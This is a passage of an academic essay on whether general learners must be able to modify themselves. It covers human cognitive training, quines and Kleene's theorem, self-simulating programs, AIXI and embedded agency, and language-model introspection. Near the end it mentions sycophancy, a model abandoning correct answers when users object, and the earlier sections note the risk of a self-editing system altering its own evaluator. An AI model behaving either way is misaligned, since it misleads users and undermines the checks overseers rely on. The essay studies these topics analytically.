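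Osmani (2026), in *SMGI*, puts both demands into a definition of general intelligence. Under this definition, a system must be able to revise parts of its own learning set-up, such as its representations and memory, while its capacity stays bounded and its evaluators change only through protected, certified updates. The definition usefully specifies what a defender of self-application would have to build, but it cannot be evidence that general intelligence requires self-revision, because it already includes self-revision in the meaning of the term.

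### Which versions survive

In his strongest wording, Thórisson makes control over one's own cognitive growth a defining feature of generality. The 2012 editorial he wrote with colleagues is more cautious. After a series of design questions for self-programming systems, such as whether a system can learn new things about its actions and goals, the editorial concedes that calling such capacities "necessary" for general intelligence may be inappropriate. They come in degrees and enable generality to a greater or lesser extent. The polynomial learner also supports the editorial's warning about extra ways to go wrong, since a learner fixed at degree three could never have memorised the noise in its data.

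The cautious position is much easier to defend, and the strongest version of the argument that survives is roughly as follows. A learner with limited memory and time, working in environments its designers did not foresee, will probably meet some where a different learning mechanism would work better. If it can inspect and change its own mechanism, and has an evaluator that can recognise real improvements from the available data, self-application will let it handle more environments than it otherwise could.

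A general learner doesn't automatically meet either condition, so each has to be engineered separately. The evaluator can also be outside the learner. Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing control with people, because a learner left alone may get trapped in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, while one that depends on people for every decision improves only as fast as they can supervise it.

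Alexander's argument still holds as a conditional. If a system can do everything people can do, it must be able to design learners, even if it never redesigns itself.

Generality does not logically require self-rewriting. A fixed rule with enough resources could match any self-changing learner, and a system can model its own learning mechanism without being able to alter it. Schaul's inequality is true, but it gives no reason to think that a learner with more changeable parts will perform better on finite data. The regress argument is a fair criticism of rigid meta levels, but it does not show that a fully self-editing system escapes its designers' limits. Such a system still needs an evaluator, and if nothing protects the evaluator from edits, its evaluations stop being a reliable sign of improvement.

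## What people can and cannot change in their own cognition

People are the usual example of a general learner, and Thórisson uses them as one. He calls cognitive growth, the development of the cognitive mechanisms themselves, a fact of human learning. But much of the change in people's minds between birth and adulthood is maturation, so the example supports his argument only if learning itself changes the mechanisms by which people learn. Psychologists have found that the extent to which it does varies a lot from one part of cognition to another.

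### Learning to manage one's own learning

A student revising for an exam may reread a chapter three times and mistake its familiarity for knowledge. A teacher can show her how to test herself with the book closed and then study what she got wrong. Psychologists call this metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and using that knowledge to control it.

Lessons in metacognitive strategies work fairly well. *Long-term effects of metacognitive strategy instruction on student academic performance* (de Boer et al., 2018), a meta-analysis, found an average gain of 0.50 standard deviations straight after the lessons and 0.63 at a later follow-up. A gain of 0.50 would move an average student to about the 69th percentile. The true benefit may be smaller, since researchers in this field often write their own tests, which tend to show larger gains than standardised ones. Still, the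 follow-up result suggests that students keep using the strategies after the lessons end.

The student has changed the procedure that decides what she studies and when, so this is a change at the meta level. Her memory presumably still stores each fact the same way.

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought children make a related change without any lessons. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she argued that a child first masters a skill as a procedure that the rest of the mind cannot use. The child then recodes the skill in a form that other processes can inspect and reuse, and eventually in one the child can put into words.

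Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence comes from an experiment with Bärbel Inhelder in the 1970s. They asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar, and some of the blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five usually managed by feel. Those of six or seven placed every block at its midpoint and, when the weighted ones fell off, said they were impossible to balance. At eight or nine, children could balance both kinds. She interpreted this as showing that the middle group had turned a skill into a theory that things balance in the middle, which made them worse at the task until they revised it.

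The recoding is her interpretation, since the experiment shows only what the children did with the blocks. If she is right, people do something like what Lenat did for EURISKO when he split its heuristics into labelled slots, which made the heuristics easier to change sensibly. The children's temporary decline also shows that a learner can describe its own skill wrongly and perform worse as a result.

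### What learning to read does to the visual system

Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for reading. Reading must therefore use parts of the brain that have another function before a person learns to read.

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better someone read, the more strongly the visual word form area, a patch of the left visual cortex, responded to strings of letters. Reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation in that response. In good readers, the primary visual cortex, where cortical processing of images begins, also responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical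 ones, presumably because lines of print run horizontally. An area that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly in readers as in non-readers. Nearly all these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

Readers and non-readers differ in other ways too. Some of the differences that Dehaene and colleagues found in responses to faces and houses were associated with living in a town, regardless of reading skill. Studies that teach people to read can better separate the effects of reading from these other influences.

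Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, compared 21 Indian villagers who took six months of lessons in the Hindi script with nine who took none. The learners went from knowing about 10 letters to 34, and from reading less than one test word on average to seven. Activity in their visual cortex also became more closely coupled with activity in deeper brain structures that help direct the eyes and attention. However, only 30 of the 51 people who started the study were in the final analysis. The comparison group had no alternative training, so practice with any intricate symbols might have had the same effect.

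Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013) found a larger early electrical brain response to words in 20 adults after intensive literacy training, and no change in 10 who did not receive the training (*Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*).

In the best-controlled trial, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. The visual cortex's response to words, relative to pictures of cars, changed differently in the two groups. Oddly, most of the difference came from a weaker response in the spoken-language group. The letter group did not yet respond more to words than to other images, so the trial showed at most the beginning of the pattern seen in adult readers.

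Researchers disagree about whether reading takes over brain tissue needed for other things. Dehaene and colleagues found a weaker response to faces in the word form area, mainly in people who had learned to read as children. Yeatman and colleagues found no such trade-off. In the letter group, children with larger increases in their response to words also tended to have larger increases in their response to faces. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, argue that reading reuses existing visual machinery and leaves its old functions intact. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, an account of the same study, learning to read did not shrink or displace the areas for faces, houses and tools. Any harm to existing abilities seems to be small.

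The benefits are also fairly specific. The editorial *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no effect on scores in general tests of visual skill. It suggests that reading may change only the visual habits that interfere with it. For example, the visual system initially treats mirror images as the same, which is useful for recognizing objects such as cups but makes it hard to tell b from d.

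Learning to read clearly changes part of the cognitive system, but the learner doesn't decide to retune her visual cortex or need to know how it works. She practises letters in a script that other people invented, usually with a teacher, and the retuning follows. She, therefore, modifies her own cognition with hardly any knowledge of it. She also depends on outside help, which is consistent with Thórisson's claim that human intelligence probably could not get started without parents, school and society.

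In the notation used earlier for Turing's puzzle, the tuning of the visual cortex belongs to $r$, the changeable part of the system. The biological rules by which neurons strengthen or weaken their connections look more like part of $F$, the fixed part. These studies show that those rules can produce a reading circuit in an adult, but they did not test whether learning to read changes the rules.

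### Illusions that survive an explanation

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins, which point outwards on one line and back inwards on the other. One line looks longer, and it still does after people measure both with a ruler and find that they are equal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such cases in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to argue that perception relies on modules, specialised systems that cannot draw on most of what a person believes. The module that estimates length cannot use the belief about the ruler. Fodor thought this restriction was useful as well as limiting. An animal that has to recognise a predator has no time to consult everything it knows, and a perceptual system closed to beliefs and wishes is less likely to show the animal what it hopes to see.

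Experience does affect the illusion, which is a common objection to Fodor's argument. The illusion weakens when people judge the lines many times, and its strength varies between societies. McCauley and Henrich (2006) therefore asked separately whether a belief can change perception immediately and whether long experience can change it over time. Fodor's argument holds up reasonably well on the first question and badly on the second. The reading studies fit this distinction, since months of practice change visual responses that no belief could change immediately.

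This matters for self-application because the person looking at the lines knows that her visual system is making an error, and in which direction, but cannot use this self-knowledge to correct the system. Instead, she compensates by trusting the ruler. Pilots do the same when they learn to trust their instruments over their sense of balance in cloud.

### Trying to enlarge working memory

Working memory holds a few items in mind while a person does something with them, such as carrying digits in mental arithmetic. Because so much reasoning and learning depends on it, enlarging it would come close to improving the general learning mechanism. Many researchers have tried to enlarge it through training. A typical exercise is the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, three steps earlier. The task gets harder as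 they improve. Some early studies reported that a few weeks of this training raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, pooled controlled studies of computerised training in healthy adults. The gains, in standard deviations relative to control groups, shrink quickly as the test moves away from the exercise:

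| Test after training | Comparisons | People | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks very similar to the trained one | 18 | 1,521 | 1.14 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 52 | 3,737 | 0.18 |
| Fluid intelligence | 33 | 2,729 | 0.007 |

On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains come to about 17 points, just under 3 points, and a tenth of a point, respectively. The confidence interval for fluid intelligence extends to 0.118 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with an average gain of nearly 2 points, but not much more. Longer training did not produce larger gains in working memory.

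*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 87 studies that found the same pattern. Gains were about 0.8 on trained or very similar tasks, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on measures related to intelligence.

Other kinds of training do not seem to do better. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering video games, music, chess and exercise games as well as working-memory training. The average effect on abilities only loosely related to the training was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they corrected for publication bias and kept only studies whose control group did some other activity, which helps to rule out placebo effects. The differences between types of training were no larger than chance would produce.

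Even the gains on similar tasks may not mean a larger working memory. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out that they could come from a better underlying skill or from a strategy that suits both tasks. Strategy alone can produce large gains. *Acquisition of a memory skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than 230 hours and raised his span from 7 digits to almost 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to code groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six.

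The most serious dissenting result comes from *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which children aged six and seven trained their working memory during ordinary lessons. Their working memory improved, as did their geometry, fluid intelligence and impulse control. According to the working-paper version, the gains beyond working memory became fully visible only after 12 to 13 months. Three years later, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

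Rodas and colleagues could not have detected an effect like this, because they included only adults and only tests taken straight after training. A delay also makes sense if a child with slightly better working memory learns more from each lesson for a year. But Gobet and Sala's corrected estimate of the effect of working-memory training in typically developing children was 0.01, from 15 samples. One trial does not overturn that estimate, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with long follow-ups.

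Another positive result comes from *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, which reports that training several control functions together made older adults better at remembering to do things later, such as checking their blood pressure after two minutes. This kind of remembering probably uses the trained functions directly, so the two are much more closely related than a memory exercise and general reasoning are.

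### What the human example supports

People can readily change their strategies and their knowledge about how they learn. With months of practice, they can also develop specialised perceptual systems, as they do when they learn to read. Adults have had very little success improving the general capacities that all their learning depends on.

Someone could object that this defines the learning mechanism too narrowly. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes layers of the human mind that monitor and manage other mental processes. He thinks these layers develop over many years and change the mind's architecture as they do, and he criticises researchers who define an architecture as fixed, since that definition rules out such development. If the habits a student uses to direct her own study count as part of her learning mechanism, people change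 their learning mechanisms all the time. This is the ambiguity that Goertzel found in self-programming. But a broader definition would not be enough to support Thórisson's argument, because a gain of half a standard deviation is much smaller than the orders of magnitude he hopes for.

There is a decent case that people are less general than they seem. A person can keep only a few items in mind, and practice has never raised that number to a few hundred. Hardly anyone can picture a four-dimensional object, and most adults struggle to hear sound contrasts that their first language lacks. People also chose most of the tasks they use to judge generality, which makes them look more general. If generality comes in degrees, a learner that could enlarge its own working memory might well solve problems that no person can.

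The other conclusion is that a learning mechanism can be general without being fully applicable to itself. People with much the same learning machinery have learned to farm, navigate by the stars, prove theorems and fly aircraft, largely by accumulating knowledge, inventing better methods and passing both on. They also used tools to get around their limits. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a twelve-year-old can do it with pencil and paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results. On this view, a fixed mechanism that can learn new procedures and use external memory can handle a very wide range of tasks.

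The two conclusions are compatible, since people could be very general and still fall short of what is possible. The second is a bigger problem for the strongest version of Thórisson's claim. If control over one's own cognitive growth has to include rewriting the basic mechanism, people do not qualify. He could accept that people are not truly general, but then he could no longer cite them as an example of a general learner that works this way. If changing strategies and perceptual skills is enough, people qualify easily, but the requirement becomes much weaker.

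Deeper self-change might still be useful to a system that could manage it. People have poor access to their own workings. Sloman compares introspection to a voltmeter, which can be wrong about the voltage even though it cannot be wrong about what voltage it reports. Similarly, a person can be wrong about what is going on in her mind, even though she knows how it seems to her. She also cannot directly edit her neural connections, even if she knows which ones to change. She may therefore fail to enlarge her working memory because she lacks a description of her own workings and a means of changing them. A program that can read and edit its own code does not face those obstacles in the same form.

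## How a system can contain and simulate a description of itself

A program that can read its own code seems to face a logical obstacle. A complete description of a system covers everything in it, so if the system stores that description, the description must also cover itself, including the part that covers itself, and so on without end. For example, if a 1,000-character program contained an exact copy of its own text, the copy would take up all 1,000 characters and leave no room for an instruction that uses it.

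A finite program cannot hold a literal copy of itself alongside anything else, but it can hold a shorter text and compute the rest from it.

### Programs that print themselves

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name `c`. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, which Python can fill with a piece of text in quotation marks. The second half fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the whole program. (Inside a template, Python needs two percent signs to print one.)

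The template is 21 characters long and the program is 41. The program uses the template twice, as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills the gap, so the template never has to contain itself.

Once a program can produce its own text, it can do more than print it. This variant prints 51, which is its own length:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

A draughts program with a longer template could locate its own rule for crediting moves and write out a copy of itself with a different rule.

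A quine's description is complete only relative to Python, because it leaves out the interpreter that runs it. A program that is supposed to change its interpreter too must include the interpreter in its own text, and something else must then run that interpreter. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that this is a trade-off. A system can't change how its surroundings do the work it leaves to them, but including more of that machinery in itself makes its description longer.

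### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann solved the same problem for machines that build machines. Factory machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while organisms have offspring as complex as they are. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could do the same. His imaginary machine floats among a large supply of elementary parts and has four components:

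- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description on a tape;
- a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape, which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has all four components, although the tape describes only three.

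The tape can be as long as needed because it does not have to describe itself. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a working version on a simulated grid, with a body of 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315.

Like the quine, the machine uses one text in two ways. Thórisson and colleagues generalize this in their editorial on self-programming, where they say that an item in a system can be data or a running instruction, but not both at once unless the system duplicates it.

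Von Neumann also considered the effects of random changes to the tape. If a change affects the description of a component that plays no part in reproduction, the offspring will have a different version of that component and pass it on. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller will probably leave the offspring sterile. He concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make more complex ones.

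A system can apply an operation to itself by editing its description while its working parts stay intact, and then building from the edited version. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, notes that the constructor does not rewrite the description during construction, so some part is exempt from the operation while it runs.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The quine is a single program that obtains its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works in general. Let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes, and let $f$ be any procedure that turns program texts into program texts and always finishes. Kleene's second recursion theorem says that there is a program $e$ for which

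$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\simeq$ means that the two programs behave alike on every input. In other words, for any systematic way of altering programs, there is some program whose behaviour the alteration does not affect. For example, let $f$ add an instruction to print "hello" at the start of any program. A program that prints "hello" forever behaves the same with one more "hello" in front.

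The proof uses a text twice, as the quine does. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be a program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs the program that $u$ outputs. Let $v$ be a program that takes $u$ and outputs $f(d(u))$, and let $e = d(v)$. Running $e$ runs $v$ on $v$'s own text, which gives $f(d(v))$, and then runs $f(d(v))$. Since $d(v)$ is $e$, running $e$ amounts to running $f(e)$.

To get a quine, let $f(x)$ be a program that prints $x$. By the theorem, there is then a program $e$ that prints $e$. More generally, a programmer can write "obtain your own source code" anywhere in a program, and the theorem guarantees that some program carries out that instruction.

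### Simulating oneself and predicting oneself

A program that can access its own source code can also simulate running it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply Kleene's theorem to a procedure $f_T$ that simulates any program for at most $T$ steps. This gives a program that simulates its own first $T$ steps. The limit is necessary because the theorem requires a procedure that always finishes, and simulating a program that never stops would take forever.

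Even a program that does stop cannot simulate its whole run step by step, because the run includes the simulation. If each simulated step takes ten real steps, a program that simulates its first 1,000 steps spends about 10,000 steps doing so, and by then the simulation is far behind the real run.

Perhaps a cleverer method could forecast the outcome without going through every step. A short argument shows that no method can do this for all programs. Suppose $P$ is a forecaster that takes any program that outputs 0 or 1, always finishes, and always forecasts the output correctly. Now write a program $D$ that obtains its own source code, runs $P$ on it and does the opposite:

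$$\text{output of } D = 1 - P(D)$$

$D$ outputs 0 if $P$ forecasts 1, and 1 if $P$ forecasts 0, so the forecast is always wrong and $P$ cannot exist. Alexander's agent, which had instructions to act differently from its own source code, runs into the same contradiction.

The argument does not rule out a forecaster that is right about most programs, or about programs that cannot use its forecasts. If a program must finish within a million steps, an outside computer can run it for a million steps and read the output. The program cannot compute this forecast within its own million steps, so it cannot use the forecast to do the opposite of what is forecast.

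A learner may make its own forecasts false by acting on them, though it would rarely do so deliberately. Suppose the draughts program forecasts that it will lose a certain kind of endgame and therefore avoids it. The forecast was useful, but it never comes true. Self-prediction therefore works best when it is conditional, with the program predicting what it would do if it reached the endgame.

### A program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself

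Zhang, Yuan and Zhang extend bounded self-simulation into a program for self-improvement, which works in rounds:

1. It recovers its own source code and simulates it for up to $T$ steps.
2. An evaluator $V$ assesses the simulated run.
3. A modifier $M$ uses the assessment to write a new version of the source code, which the computer runs in the next round.

Kleene's theorem supplies a program $\omega$ that does this to itself:

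$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

In the draughts program, $V$ might count wins in a few simulated games, and $M$ might edit the credit rule when the count is low. $M$ and $V$ can be almost anything as long as they always finish, so the framework covers evolutionary search as well as learning from rewards. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments with such a program.

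Its first main theorem is that a program of this kind can reach any source code in a finite number of rounds, while every version before the last still works as a self-improvement program. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and stores each one as inactive data. When it reaches the target text, a final modifier outputs that text as the next program.

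The proof also covers the kernel, the part of the program that does the simulating and copying. Overwriting the kernel while it runs could crash the program, so the program stores the new kernel as inactive data, redirects execution to it, and only then overwrites the old one.

The theorem shows that this architecture puts no part of the code permanently out of reach. It doesn't guarantee that the target is any good, and the target could be a program that crashes immediately. The search in the proof is also hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives $10^{40}$ texts of just 20 characters.

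The theorem is also too broad. It is stated for every program of this kind, but each program's own $M$ and $V$ determine its next version. If $M$ always returns the source code unchanged, the program stays the same. The proof chooses a modifier and an evaluator to suit the target, so it shows only that for every target, some choice of $M$ and $V$ leads to it.

### When a system needs a description of itself

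The second main theorem in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang goes in the other direction. It says that a system capable of complete, directed self-modification must contain three things: a working body, a description from which it can regenerate that body, and an interpreter that reads the description. The theorem depends on what these terms mean:

- **Complete:** the system can write any text into any part of its source code while leaving the rest unchanged, and the new version can still do the same.
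- **Directed:** the system computes each edit itself, from its source code and any outside inputs. Random damage and edits by other people do not count.
- **Self-contained:** nobody hands the system its own source code, so it has to produce its self-description internally.

In the proof, the system must make an edit that changes nothing. To write out its next version, it must therefore write out its entire source code, which is a complete description of itself. It cannot store a literal copy of itself, so it must store a description and expand it, as a quine does.

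The theorem's most important assumption is that the program is self-contained. A Python program can usually read its own source file with a couple of lines of code, without any quine. Many agents that edit their own code work this way, so the theorem does not apply to them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this exception but argue that such a system still depends on outside support and is therefore not fully autonomous.

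Whether a program that reads its own source file contains a description of itself depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the disk counts as part of the system, there are again two parts, with the file as the description and the copy running in memory as the body. However, an operating system that the program did not write reads the file.

The proof also seems to require that each edit produce a complete new text. A program that could overwrite one line of its own memory in place would carry out the empty edit by doing nothing, so it would not have to produce its source code.

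An outside reward does not affect the theorem. A person can tell the system which versions are better, but the system still needs access to its own code to make the edits.

### The threshold conjecture

From these results, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make a much bigger claim, the Introspection Threshold Conjecture, that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its initial program has the self-simulating architecture described above. Less formally, they suspect that each round can bring real gains only if self-modelling reaches a critical level, and that otherwise errors accumulate and improvement stalls.

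The paper's second theorem concerns systems that can make every possible edit to themselves. It does not prove that a system needs this ability to keep improving, and a system could improve for a long time even with some code it cannot edit. The right architecture would not guarantee improvement either, since the paper also proves that no general procedure can decide which changes are improvements.

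The analogy with von Neumann is also weaker than it looks. The paper associates blind, random changes with systems below the threshold, but in von Neumann's account, machines above the critical size become more complex through random changes to the tape. His machines need a self-description but do not need to understand it or choose their own edits.

The paper offers no measure of self-modelling that would locate the threshold, and it leaves open whether the transition would be sudden. Its claim that current language models fall short is based on experiments with those models, and the theorems alone do not establish it.

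### Why AIXI has no place for itself

The best-known mathematical ideal of a general learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it can interact with any computable environment and learn any learnable task. AIXI considers every program $q$ that might be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It discards the programs that its history contradicts, and gives each of the others the weight

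$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it, because it needs unlimited computation, and even then a program could only approach its choices in the limit.

AIXI does not consider that it might be part of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating her. The programs AIXI considers take its actions as inputs, and none describes how AIXI chooses those actions, so none can represent an event in the world that rewrites AIXI's policy.

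Adding such programs is difficult because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Learners like AIXI, which update the weights of their hypotheses by Bayes' rule, are guaranteed to end up with accurate predictions only if the true world is among those hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and AIXI fails to meet it in a world that contains such an agent.

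This is a difficulty for Thórisson's claim, because AIXI is about as general as a learner can be in theory, yet its learning mechanism does not apply to itself. A defender of the claim could reply that this limitation keeps AIXI from being truly general.

### Putting the agent back into the world

The simplest repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, which they call joint AIXI. It gives the agent a single model of itself and its surroundings, but the usual learning guarantees no longer apply.

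Wyeth and Hutter show that when an environment simply repeats each action back to the agent, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this, although a person would notice it almost at once. The failure may not matter much in practice, since it requires a specially chosen sequence of actions that the agent might never produce. A standard correction, which rescales the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one, lets it learn any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers. Whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

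A more thorough repair uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle might tell whether any ordinary program halts, but it would take a stronger oracle to tell whether a machine that consults the first one halts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the resulting hierarchy, in which no machine can answer such questions about machines of its own type.

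That rules out agents that model each other as equals. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who both play to win cannot both predict each other better than chance, because that would lead to the same sort of contradiction as the program $D$.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the hierarchy with an oracle that answers questions about machines that have access to the same oracle. A typical question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

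This is enough to handle the contrary program $D$. Suppose $D$ queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, $D$ always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, $D$ always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, $D$ outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in this case because the probability equals the threshold. The earlier argument against a perfect forecaster assumed that the forecast was always definite.

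With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain itself and others like it. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents built on such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium when they interact, so none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle more closely the longer it runs.

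The main drawback is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as a serious limitation. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Presumably, an agent that can already compute everything relevant has little reason to look for a faster way to think. The oracle must also give definite odds for machines that never finish, and those odds may be arbitrary.

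*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids those arbitrary odds with a different oracle. Its agents consider whole universes, each of which is a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. A universe therefore includes the way the agent learns. The new oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$. The predictions average over programs, and programs that never finish add nothing to the average. Because these programs may themselves consult the oracle, the definition is circular, and the main technical result is a proof that a consistent solution exists. The agent's predictions then become accurate in every universe of this kind, including those that contain the agent.

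This repair requires all the agents to start with the same weights on the same hypotheses, whereas a reflective oracle allows them to start with different ones. It also limits the number of questions an agent can ask before each action, so the agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while an agent with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

Self-prediction can also change how an agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to classical game theory, an agent should defect even when it plays against an exact copy of itself. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues can treat their own choice as evidence about what the copy will do, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is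 rational, and a better self-model does not settle the question.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards putting the agent into the world. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

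### Parts whose effects a system can read

A system on a real computer has no oracle to predict what it will do, and reading its own source code may not help much. The draughts program could print every line of its code and still be unable to identify which line makes it lose endgames.

This is why Thórisson and colleagues want small, simple components whose effects the system can work out by itself. They call these effects a component's operational semantics. A programmer can look them up in a manual, but a system that acquires most of its knowledge on its own has to infer them by watching the components run.

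Suppose the draughts program has one component of 5,000 lines that chooses moves. If the program switches this component off, it learns only that it can no longer play. Suppose instead that it has hundreds of small rules, one of which subtracts three points from any move that leaves a king exposed. The program can switch that rule off, play a few hundred games and count how often it loses kings. The results give it a fairly good indication of what the rule does and some basis for changing it.

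According to Thórisson and colleagues, a system can combine small components into larger ones and still inspect the pieces. They also think its designers need to give it a few basic concepts about its types of component. Other things being equal, they expect a system to be able to grow more if it has fewer and simpler types of component. They add that the computer must be fast enough, because a system made of tiny pieces has more to execute and might respond too late.

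The editorial does not test this requirement, and small components are clearly not enough to meet it. A thousand rules form almost 500,000 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that the system would miss by testing each rule alone. Neural networks are an even clearer case. Their operations are very simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but the effect of a single weight on the network's behaviour depends on a huge number of other weights. A language model that could print all its billions of weights would have a complete description of its own network, but would still have almost everything to learn about how it behaves.

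## How much current language models know about their own workings

A language model that cannot interpret its own weights can still answer questions about itself. When people ask why it gave some answer, or what it would do in some situation, it nearly always produces a plausible reply. But it could produce such replies without any access to its own workings, because its training text is full of people describing their own minds.

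### Three things a model might know

Suppose a model tends to give up correct answers when a user objects, a habit known as sycophancy. It may have learned from its training data that language models in general often do this, which may or may not be true of this one. It might also know a pattern in its own behaviour, for example that it gives way more often on law than on chemistry. Finally, it might know its present internal state, for example that it is about to give way even though its activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) still favour the first answer.

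To apply its learning mechanism to itself, a system most needs to know the regularities in its own behavior. It can't set out to fix a habit without knowing that it has the habit and where it is worst. General facts about language models can suggest remedies but can't establish whether a particular model needs them. Access to its present state would help the system catch a mistake as it happens, and perhaps find the cause, but a system that can test modified copies of itself could manage without that access. Knowledge of the regularities can come from introspection or from a log of past conversations, and the source matters little unless introspection takes less work or covers situations that nobody has tested.

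### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can know things about itself that another model cannot learn by studying it. A typical question gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

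"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

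Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently computes its answer and then works out the property in question, an informal version of self-simulation. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The advantage of predicting oneself over predicting another model also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5%.

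The positive result may have a less interesting explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, which alone could make one a poor predictor of the other. A model inclined to write "Fuji" already favors that word when it processes the question, while a model inclined to write "Everest" must first overcome its own tendency.

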